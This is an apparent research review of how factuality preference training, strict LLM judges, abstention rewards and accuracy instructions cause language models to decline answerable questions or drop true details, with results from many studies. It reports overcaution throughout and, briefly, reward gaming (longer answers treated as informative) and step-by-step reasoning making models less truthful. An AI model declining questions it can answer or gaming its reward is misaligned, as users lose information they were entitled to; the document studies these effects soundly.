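Many developers use preference training to make models helpful, but people or judges sometimes prefer a confident falsehood. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces F-DPO, a version of DPO modified to address this. F-DPO labels both answers in a pair as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them. It also adds a penalty so that the model learns more from pairs in which only one answer is factual.

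GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using a very strict prompt. Under this prompt, a whole answer is a hallucination if it contains any factual errors, unsupported claims or "unverifiable statements". A single true detail that the judge couldn't confirm might turn a good answer into a negative example. The prompt also counts vagueness and missing critical facts as faults, which should discourage a model from leaving things out. The study doesn't separate the two effects.

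Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven open-weight models and scored their helpfulness from 0 to 10 on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests. Six models scored the same as before or slightly higher. Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00, and the share of its answers that the judge considered inadequate rose from 4% to 6%. The researchers suggest that extreme optimisation for factuality may have suppressed answers that were well written but uncertain.

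The reported figures don't support that explanation very well, because accuracy and helpfulness moved in the same direction on both tests. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B became less helpful, and its factuality score also fell, from 8.48 to 8.33. On held-out questions from the training collection, its hallucination rate dropped from 42% to 8% and its helpfulness rose from 4.76 to 7.07.

These scores are weak evidence of whether answers kept valid detail, because the judge gave each answer a single score for clarity, completeness, relevance and organisation combined. An answer that lost three true details but gained a clearer structure could keep the same score.

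*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) tested detail more directly, using questions with several correct answers ranked by how informative they are. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model could correctly reply with the United States, Honolulu, or the name of the hospital and its full location. A correct answer at rank j scores 1/√j, where rank 1 is the most informative, so these answers score 0.58, 0.71 and 1. Declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

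This reward determines how sure a model should be before it adds a detail. A model that is certain of the country can name it and receive 0.58. Naming the hospital yields 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the expected reward is higher only if the model is more than 79% sure. A reward for precision alone would never favour naming the hospital, because the extra detail could only add a risk of error.

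After training on 3,000 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave more specific answers. On GRANOLA QA, a test that gives more credit for more specific answers, its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. On QAMPARI, where each question has a list of correct answers, it found 17.4% of them, up from 8.9%, while its precision stayed at about 22.5%. So the model gave more correct detail without becoming less accurate. But all of that detail was in the datasets' answer lists, so these tests don't measure how training affected unlisted true details.

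Rewarding detail can also cause errors. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's mistakes on ordinary factual questions. In 13% of them, its answer was much longer than the original model's, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

The trained model also declined many more questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the original Llama-3.1-8B answered everything and got 28.9% right. The trained version attempted only about 35% of the questions and got 61.7% of those right. For every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 13 and right answers from 29 to about 22. The model became over-cautious if it could have avoided that many wrong answers while giving up fewer right ones.

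### The utility-error curve

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose a curve that shows this cost. Suppose a model assigns a confidence to each of its answers. We gradually withhold answers, starting with the least confident. At each step, we plot the share of the original right answers that remain (the model's utility) against the error rate among all remaining answers.

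In one simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and its confidence is well *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it withholds about 39 right ones and 23 wrong ones, leaving 36 right and 2 wrong.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to withhold. For that, it needs to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. As in the side-by-side test for judges described earlier, 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

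The simulated model has an AUROC of 0.71. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of its right answers to reach the same error rate, and it would lose less than 5% only at 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Their argument concerns short answers from models that can't look anything up, and a model with a search tool could do better.

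A model's right answers can be plotted against its error rate as it becomes more or less willing to answer. Making the model more reluctant only moves it along this curve, while making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones raises the curve. Yona and colleagues write that reported reductions in hallucination are often only moves along the curve, and they ask researchers to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

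The results from Cohen and colleagues come close to meeting that standard. They also ran the original Llama-3.1-8B with a confidence threshold, so that it withheld its least confident answers. On Natural Questions, it was right on 49.6% of the questions it attempted and 18.7% of all questions. The trained model scored 61.7% and 21.5%, and it also did better on both measures on the other four question sets, so the training did more than make the model reluctant to answer. The threshold was crude, though, because it used only the probability of the first piece of text the model produced, and a better measure of confidence would narrow the gap.

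For long answers, we can compare supported and unsupported claims in the same way. Deleting claims can't increase the number of supported ones. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for precision and relevance went from 23.5 supported claims to 29.0 and from 22.1 unsupported claims to 10.8, so it must have done more than delete claims. But these counts don't measure relevance, and the version with the lowest win rate did even better on them, with 38.3 supported claims and 10.5 unsupported ones. Their fine-tuned model gained precision but lost supported claims, so it may simply have traded one for the other.

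*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares the probe-filtered model with one trained using the random filter. The two wrote answers of similar length and declined about as often, but the probe-filtered model made more supported claims per answer (about 8.0 against 6.7) and fewer unsupported ones (about 2.5 against 5.8). It had become better at choosing what to include, but it had also become much briefer, and it lost more supported claims through brevity than it gained through better choices. The F-DPO results don't allow this comparison, because average scores for factuality and helpfulness don't show how much valid information each model gave at a matched error rate.

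Yona and colleagues recommend keeping a doubtful claim and saying that it is doubtful, which would avoid much of the loss of information. A model that is 60% sure Elizabeth Hartman was nominated for an Academy Award could write that she may have been nominated. The reader would get the information and a reason to check it. But if a factuality reward treats hedged and confident claims alike, hedging doesn't raise the model's reward, and the model still scores better by leaving the nomination out.

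## Experiments that use strict grading as the training reward

The factuality rewards in the previous section score an answer's claims one by one. In other training schemes, a judge accepts or rejects the whole answer, and the writer gets a smaller reward for "I don't know" than for an accepted answer. When the judge rejects a right answer, the writer would have received more reward by declining, so a judge that rejects too many right answers can train the writer to decline questions it could answer correctly.

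Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs, using judges like the one that rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic. Each run trained a writer, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B (both small open-weight models), on 750 short factual questions and tested it on about 750 others. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The writer answered each question eight times, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. "Rome" therefore scored higher than "I don't know" if the judge accepted it and lower if the judge rejected it, whether or not it was true.

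### How many right answers a strict judge must reject

At its default threshold, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70–80% of the untrained writers' answers, many of them wrong, and writers trained with it learned to answer almost everything. The researchers fixed this by tightening the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, but this meant that it also rejected many right ones.

Suppose 60 of a writer's 100 answers are right and the judge accepts 35. Even if all 35 are right, the judge has rejected the other 25 right answers, or 42% of them. In general, if a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A, it can accept at most A of the right ones. It must then reject at least ρ − A of them, unless A is larger than ρ. Dividing by ρ gives the smallest possible share of right answers rejected:

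max(0, 1 − A/ρ)

This holds regardless of the judge's factual knowledge. Yue and Vance selected the questions about the best-known subjects from PopQA, a large set of factual questions, and Llama answered 83% of them correctly. The strict Qwen judge accepted 37% of all the answers, so it had to reject about 56% of the correct ones. It rejected 56% of them and accepted only 2% of the wrong ones, which is close to the fewest errors possible at that acceptance rate. The damage depended on which correct answers it rejected.

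A strictly worded prompt had much less effect than the threshold. When the researchers told the same judge to say yes only if it was certain the answer was fully correct, it rejected 12.6% of Llama's right answers, up from 11.2%.

### Twelve answers about former states

The PopQA training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12. To see what Llama learned from this, Yue and Vance wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it declined to give 98% of those 187, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia, but still answered almost every question about present-day states.

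The table shows how often Llama declined under different graders. The answer key lists the accepted answers for each question. The last two columns cover only capitals that Llama knew before training.

| Grader used as the reward | All new PopQA questions | Former-state capitals | Present-day capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 1% | 0% | 0% |
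| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 26% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 48% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 61% | 98% | 1% |

Llama could still produce most of the capitals it had declined to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

Strictness alone explains part of the loss. The researchers graded with the answer key but rejected enough right answers at random that Llama declined about as often as it did with the strict judges. Llama then withheld 50% of the former-state capitals. The other writer, Qwen2.5-7B, withheld 19% with random rejections and 82% with the strict Qwen judge.

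To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve by hand. They copied the milder setting, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the key. Over three runs each, Llama declined an average of 5% of unseen questions about former-state capitals with all twelve answers accepted (range 0–13%) and 90% with all twelve rejected (79–100%). Llama declined only 8% and 6% of new questions overall, so a developer who monitored the overall rate would have missed the loss of answers about these capitals.

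When trained with a copy of a stricter judge's verdicts, Llama declined 31% of the former-state capitals if none of the twelve were rejected, 85% if four were, and 97% if all twelve were. Each setting had only two runs, and in one of the runs with none rejected Llama still declined 54%, so other rejections in the training data must matter too.

Llama was also more extreme than its judge. The strict Qwen judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's right answers about former states and 86% of those about present-day ones, but Llama declined 98% of the time for former states and 1% for present-day ones. The size of the rewards may explain this. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that let a model choose between a guaranteed amount and an attempt that a checker may reject. Their basic rule is that training favours the attempt when its acceptance rate multiplied by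 its reward exceeds the guaranteed amount. With rewards of 1 for an accepted answer and 0.5 for declining, a writer that treats all former states alike does best to decline whenever the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers about them. The Qwen writer followed this pattern less closely.

### Better judges and other graders

Combining judges did not help, because they rejected many of the same answers. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, led Llama to decline 95% of the capitals of former states. When the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, neither writer declined any capital it had known.

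Showing the Qwen judge the reference answer also prevented the loss at the default threshold. But when the researchers made this judge accept only 35% of answers, Llama declined about 73% of the former-state capitals. If the quota is too small, the judge has to reject many correct answers even though it can see the reference.

Yue and Vance's remedy uses the writer's own answers instead of a judge. Before training, the writer answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agree, that answer earns the full reward during training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns any reward. Averaged over six combinations of writer and dataset, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on a 100-point scale, and Llama declined to answer only 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method can fail when a writer is confidently wrong. In one combination,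 it scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key because answers that just passed the vote were right less than half the time.

An answer key that is too narrow can cause the same trouble. On NQ-open, a set of real search questions, the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. These rejections were spread over all kinds of question, and the models learned to decline in general. Llama declined 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Those four runs also seem to have lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% before training.

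*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. When a language model checked the answers, the trained model was right on 56.6% of questions, wrong on 19.4% and declined the other 24%. With a simple rule-based checker, the published scores imply that it was right on none, wrong on 3.6% and declined about 96%. The likely cause is that the rules rejected right answers with unexpected wording, but Wei and colleagues don't report how often that happened. Their main result, from the language-model checker, is also evidence that scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer need not make a model over-cautious. The model learned to decline more often and still gave more right answers than before training, when it was right on 48.8% of the questions.

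Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models learned to avoid the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. False rejections may have done less harm here because the models got no reward for declining. But the models could also give the same answer in another format, whereas a writer whose judge rejects "Rome" has no other right answer to give, so the comparison doesn't show that rewarding declining makes false rejections more harmful.

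### The price of declining

A writer can become over-cautious even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The judge had the correct answers, and the model earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers varied the reward for declining to answer. They trained some models from scratch and others after a "cold start", in which the model first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

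| Start | Reward for declining | Declined | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – |
| From scratch | Adjusted | 24.6% | 45.9% | 59.1% |
| Cold start | 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Cold start | Adjusted | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The model trained from scratch declined almost everything, even though a 0.05 reward should make declining worthwhile only when the model has less than a 5% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to declining being much easier than a multi-step search.

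The way the training method scales rewards probably contributed. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 attempts are wrong and one declines, the one that declines scores 3.9 standard deviations above the average, whether the reward for declining is 0.05 or 0.5. A model that rarely succeeds early in training would produce many such groups.

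The remedy, marked "Adjusted" in the table, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. The researchers first estimate p, the share of attempts at the question that a model trained without a reward for declining gets right. The reward for declining starts at 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If p is 30%, this reward is 0.70 when γ is 1, but only about 0.21 when γ is 0.2, the value used in the table. With γ at 0.2, answering earns a higher reward on average than declining whenever the model is right more than about a quarter of the time.

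The reward for declining also changes during training. It falls if the model declines more often than the estimates predict, approaching −1 if the model declines everything, and rises if the model declines too rarely.

After a cold start, the model got more questions right overall with the adjusted reward than with the fixed reward of 0.2, and was right more often when it answered. It had therefore become more willing to answer and better at judging when to do so. But the adjustment relies on an accurate estimate of p. If a judge wrongly rejected answers about former states, p would be too low for those questions and the reward for declining them would rise. The study also tested only one model.

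*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) proposes changing the training questions instead, by adding irrelevant passages to evidence that is sufficient to answer them. The model then has to practise answering despite the irrelevant passages, and can't learn to decline whenever the evidence looks imperfect.

Caution can also spread from hard questions to easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The model lost points for wrong answers but not for declining, and the mixture was hard enough that answering everything would have lost points overall. On 500 easier questions held out from training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most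 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering.

No judge wrongly rejected an answer in that experiment, so a reluctant writer is not by itself evidence of an over-strict judge. This makes Yue and Vance's test with twelve hand-set verdicts important. Che and colleagues recommend having the writer answer every question and report its confidence during training, and applying a threshold for declining only afterwards.

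### Matched and mismatched training answers

Training can also teach a model to reject bad claims without rejecting good ones. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (Yin, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim well enough to act on it. The flawed claims had defects such as survivorship bias, where the data leave out the cases that failed. The model first learned to imitate 1,063 example answers, then was trained by reinforcement learning with a judge providing the reward. A placebo version was trained the same way, but with the answers shuffled so they no longer matched the claims.

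| Model | Flawed claims correctly refused (40 outputs) | Valid claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 8.9% |
| Matched answers | 100% | 1.1% |
| Shuffled answers | 5% | 91.1% |

With matched answers, the model refused more flawed claims and fewer valid ones, which a stricter criterion alone can't produce. Even at the unfavourable ends of the published confidence intervals (91.2% and 3.1%), its sensitivity (d') would be about 3.2, compared with 0.7 before training.

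The 40 outputs per model are repeated answers to only eight task templates, so they are not 40 independent tests. Only five of the 281 valid claims were explicitly held out from training, and Yin does not document that the other test items differed from the training items. High scores could therefore partly reflect memorisation.

The ratings are also uncertain. Language models did all the rating, and the figures for valid claims came from an automatic judge. On the flawed claims, an automatic judge scored the placebo at 56% correct refusals, while separate rating sessions scored it at 5%. The 91.1% figure may therefore be far from the true value.

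The experiment also provides little evidence about strict rewards, because the shuffling affected only the answers that the model imitated, not the behaviour that the reward favoured. Imitation alone had already brought the matched version to 100% on the flawed claims, so that score could not show any further improvement from the reward. The safest conclusion is that mismatched examples can teach a model to refuse indiscriminately and that well-matched ones need not.

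### From whole answers to added details

All these studies measure whether a model declines a whole question or refuses a whole claim. Leaving out a detail is different, because the writer can still earn the full reward. If a judge rejects "Selina D'Arcy, a part that brought Elizabeth Hartman an Academy Award nomination", the writer can drop the nomination and reply "Selina D'Arcy" instead of saying "I don't know". The writers in Yue and Vance's study had little chance to do this, because their instructions asked for only a few words.

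Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so they trained no models on those requests. Their clearest evidence about detail concerns answer length. A grader that rewarded long answers made writers give longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. When another judge, OLMo-2-13B, provided the reward, Llama's answers on NQ-open roughly doubled in length, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct. A judge that regularly rejected answers with added details could plausibly teach a writer to give short answers even when it could give more correct information. None of these studies trained a writer with such a judge.

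## Instructions to be accurate given to the model that answers

A writer can also become over-cautious without any training, because a sentence in its prompt can have the same effect. Three such instructions are easy to confuse, but they ask the writer to leave out different things. Suppose a writer has a cast list for *A Patch of Blue* and has to say which role Elizabeth Hartman played:

- **Be accurate.** The writer can mention Hartman's Academy Award nomination if it believes the nomination is real. The instruction doesn't say how sure it has to be.
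- **Abstain when unsure.** The writer should leave out the nomination, or decline to answer, if its confidence is too low.
- **Use only the supplied facts.** The writer should leave out the nomination even if it is certain, because the cast list doesn't mention awards.

A model that omits a true claim under the third instruction is following that instruction, so any over-caution comes from the choice of instruction. The studies in this section measure whether models answer questions and get the requested facts right, but none separately scores true information beyond what was requested.

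### Telling a model to be truthful

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses a task from psychology. The model plays a guide to tourists picking mushrooms. Each colour and pattern can raise or lower a mushroom's tastiness, and only the guide knows by how much. If spots are worth 1 point and red is worth 0, "Spots are +1" is true and may help a tourist choose. "Red is 0" is true but may not help, and "Spots are +2" is false but may lead the tourist to the best mushroom.

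When the models chose their own statements, preference training made both models that were tested before and after it more truthful and more helpful. Step-by-step reasoning made several models more helpful but often less truthful. For one version of Mixtral, the estimated weight given to helpfulness rose from 0.50 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only helpfulness matters). GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful.

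In a second task, the models could make a given statement or stay silent, and some prompts told them to focus on honesty. This instruction made the preference-trained Mixtral less truthful. GPT-4 Turbo responded better to it in a version of the task about recommending houses. Without the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo made true statements mainly when they would help. When it was given the instruction and reasoned step by step, it made all the true statements, so telling it to be honest led it to say more. But the model had exact information about which statements were true, and over-caution arises when a model has to judge how reliable its own knowledge is.

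Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested that situation on the 14,267 short factual questions in PopQA. A model could answer or say "I don't know", but after saying "I don't know" it had to give its best guess, so the researchers could count the right answers it had withheld. The prompt asked the model for its confidence and told it that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4.

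One version of the prompt added five principles. The first was "Always tell the truth. Do not lie or deceive", and the others were about humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. Of the prompts in these studies, this one comes closest to testing an instruction to "be accurate", although asking for evidence goes beyond that.

With the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong, up from 48%, but also 19% of those that would have been right, up from 10%. For every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from 29 to 20 and right answers from 40 to 36. (The paper's appendix lists GPT-5.5's identifier for this model, so it is unclear which of the two the researchers ran.)

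If we count a withheld wrong answer as a hit and a withheld right answer as a false alarm, d' was 1.23 without the principles and 1.22 with them, while c fell from 0.67 to 0.26. In this comparison, the principles only made the model stricter. Zong and colleagues conclude that the principles helped the model choose which answers to withhold, because the hit rate minus the false alarm rate rose from 0.38 to 0.44. But for a given d', that difference is largest when c is 0, so it can rise just because a lenient model becomes stricter.

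When the comparison was repeated with eight sets of points on each of two models, the criterion became stricter in all sixteen cases. For GPT-4o mini, d' never rose by more than 0.06. For GPT-5 mini, d' changed by less than 0.1 in four cases and rose by about 0.2 to 0.45 in the other four, so the principles may sometimes have made that model more discerning too.

Announcing a harsh penalty had almost no effect. To maximise its score, a model would have to answer only when it was at least 70% sure under a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, and over 99% sure under a 100-point penalty. But without the principles, GPT-5 mini withheld about 47% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones under the 100-point penalty, practically the same as under the 1-point penalty.

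### Limiting a model to the supplied facts

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested the third instruction on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 125 questions about entities in the Wikidata database. Canedo gave the models a strict prompt to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the facts they had used.

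In one condition, the strict prompt contained the sentence "No facts are available" in place of the facts. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the accepted answers, was 0.035. With a reworded strict prompt, it was 0.019. On the same questions, also without facts, the models averaged 0.299 with a permissive prompt to answer to the best of their knowledge. The models evidently knew many answers that they withheld under the strict prompt.

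Canedo warns that this result comes from a test with no facts in it and does not measure how much the strict prompt harms answers when a search has returned the right facts. The study tried to measure that too, but the strict prompt required a labelled answer line, which the scoring program read more reliably than the free prose allowed by the permissive prompt used for this comparison. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the program used a fallback rule for reading prose, but to raise it by 0.039 on the same responses without that rule. Both differences were statistically significant, so the study can't show whether the strict prompt helps or hurts when the search has returned the right facts.

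An earlier comparison by Canedo mixed the prompts, using the strict one when facts were present and a permissive one when they were absent. Supplying facts seemed to make answers worse on questions that required combining three or four facts. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both conditions, supplying facts clearly helped on questions requiring up to three and did no measurable harm on those requiring four, so Canedo retracted the earlier finding.

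A search can also return the wrong facts. For the question "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the supplied facts were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model that obeys the strict prompt can't say where Pope is buried, even if it knows. When Canedo deliberately gave the models facts from a different question, F1 was 0.005 under the strict prompt and 0.231 under the permissive one. The scoring problem is far too small to explain this gap. But F1 is 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer, so these scores don't show how many errors the strict prompt prevented.

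Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, used an instruction that falls between the second and third kinds. It told models to abstain when the evidence, mainly a text supplied with the question, was insufficient. The test had only 50 items. Ten were answerable from the text, and the other 40 had missing, contradictory or irrelevant evidence, some with added pressure to answer confidently.

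Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini answered 19 of the 40 questions it should have declined, and GPT-4o answered 15. With the instruction, neither model answered any of the 40, but each also declined one of the ten answerable questions. This is the study's 10% rate of over-cautious abstention. One case in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The trade-off also depends on how many of the questions are answerable. If 90 of every 100 were answerable and the observed rates held, the instruction would lead GPT-4o-mini to give nine fewer right answers and about five fewer unsupported ones.

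Hintsanen also tried a program that blocks an answer if the model's responses to repeated and reworded versions of the question disagree, or if few of the answer's words come from the supplied text. It blocked no answers to answerable questions. However, when two sources contradicted each other, both GPT-4o models often picked one side consistently, and the program let through 70% of those answers. Like token F1, its check on the answer's words would penalise extra information.

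In a further test, the models received 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions, with no accompanying text. Both GPT-4o models answered every question without the instruction and declined every question with it. GPT-3.5-turbo, which follows instructions less reliably, still answered 38 with it. Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination, so declining everything scored 100%. But the questions have known answers, and the models almost certainly knew some of them. Whether declining them all was good behaviour or extreme over-caution depends on whether a model may use what it learned in training.

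### Permission to say "I don't know"

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) had already shown a trade-off between errors and lost answers. It tested eight small models on 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation, such as who wrote a majority opinion. Some prompts told the model to respond "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

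This instruction usually raised precision, the share of attempted questions that the model got right, and lowered recall, the share of all questions that it got right. The best result came from SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal documents, when the prompt also contained five example questions with answers. Its precision rose from 63% to 81%, and its recall fell from 63% to 49%. These figures count an answer as right if it contains an accepted name. Under exact match, the higher precision would have been 36% instead of 81%.

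Zong and colleagues tested a similar instruction on PopQA, without the points, principles or confidence. The table shows right and wrong answers per hundred questions in both studies, calculated from the published rates. The model declined the remaining questions.

| Model | Study | Right, no instruction | Right, with instruction | Wrong, no instruction | Wrong, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
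| SaulLM, with examples | El Hamdani and colleagues | 63 | 49 | 37 | 11 |
| SaulLM, no examples | El Hamdani and colleagues | 61 | 10 | 39 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, with examples | El Hamdani and colleagues | 42 | 8 | 57 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | El Hamdani and colleagues | 60 | 61 | 40 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zong and colleagues | 31 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Zong and colleagues | 45 | 23 | 52 | 6 |
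| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Zong and colleagues | 56 | 48 | 44 | 23 |

For some models, whether they declined a question had little to do with whether they could answer it correctly. SaulLM without examples kept 10 right answers, compared with about 9 if it had declined the same number of questions at random. Llama 2 kept 8, compared with about 7 at random. GPT-5 mini did much better, keeping 23 compared with about 14 at random, but it still lost half of its right answers.

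The instruction had little effect on Llama 3 8B in one study, but in the other the model declined 99.8% of questions. The questions differed, but the form of the prompt may matter more. Zong and colleagues told the model that it could say "I don't know" and then give its best guess in the same response. Declining therefore didn't prevent it from answering, and a small model may have just filled in every line of the suggested format.

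GPT-5 mini answered far more questions when the prompt asked for its confidence. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt with points and principles, the share of questions it attempted fell from 56% to 25%, and its right answers fell from 36 to about 19 per hundred questions. A model may decline less often when it can report its doubt as a number. This would fit Yona and colleagues' recommendation to keep doubtful claims and say that they are doubtful.

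*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller downside. It tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones. A long system prompt made the models abstain more often when they should, and the paper reports no significant loss on the answerable questions.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. In *AbstentionBench*, the problem is usually in the question. Examples include how much prednisone to give a dog whose weight isn't stated, and which country will host the 2050 Olympics. A model can detect the problem with such questions without judging how well it remembers a fact. Every PopQA question has an answer, so the model has to make that judgment, which is harder.

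The system prompt in *AbstentionBench* describes when the model should hold back, for instance when a question is underspecified or makes a false assumption, and often calls for a clarifying question instead of a refusal. It ends with a statement that the model is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant. The short instructions in the other studies don't specify how much doubt should keep the model from answering.

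The studies also counted abstentions differently. Hintsanen counted only responses that began with the word "ABSTAIN", while Kirichenko and colleagues also counted caveats, clarifying questions and partial answers. Under the broader definition, a model that answered and added a warning could count as abstaining, although the user had lost nothing.

The claim of no significant loss is weaker than it sounds because it rests mainly on abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions it should decline and on 5 of 100 it should answer. If a prompt raises these numbers to 80 and 8, precision stays at 91%, but the model wrongly declines 60% more questions. The judge that detected abstentions was also given a label stating whether abstention was appropriate, which could have biased its verdicts in the models' favour.

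### How often released models decline

Some models often decline to answer even when nobody has told them to. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 released models with questions about randomly chosen people, businesses, paintings and other entities in Wikidata. Each question asked for an overview of about 200 words that included three specific facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 Mini 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 49%, GPT-5 10%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2% and GPT-4.1 0.3%.

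GPT-5 Mini gave less correct information than the older GPT-4.1 mini, which declined to answer in 0.4% of cases, but it made far fewer errors. The published rates imply that GPT-5 Mini gave about 33% of the requested facts correctly and GPT-4.1 mini about 49%. Facts that were wrong or missing in attempted answers made up about 17% of the total for GPT-5 Mini and 51% for GPT-4.1 mini.

These figures can't show why the models declined. Robertson and colleagues gave every model the same kind of prompt, so they didn't test the effect of any instruction. The models also differ in size, training data and training methods. Training that rewards declining could be responsible, as in the experiments with strict graders, but a small model may also decline because it knows little about obscure paintings. The researchers didn't make the models guess after declining, so nobody can tell how many right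 answers the models withheld.

The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Zong and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini attempted 97% of the PopQA questions under a plain prompt, so it does not always decline half the time. The 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. To find the cause, researchers would have to give the same questions to versions of one model that differ in a single instruction or training step, and ask for a best guess whenever the model declines.
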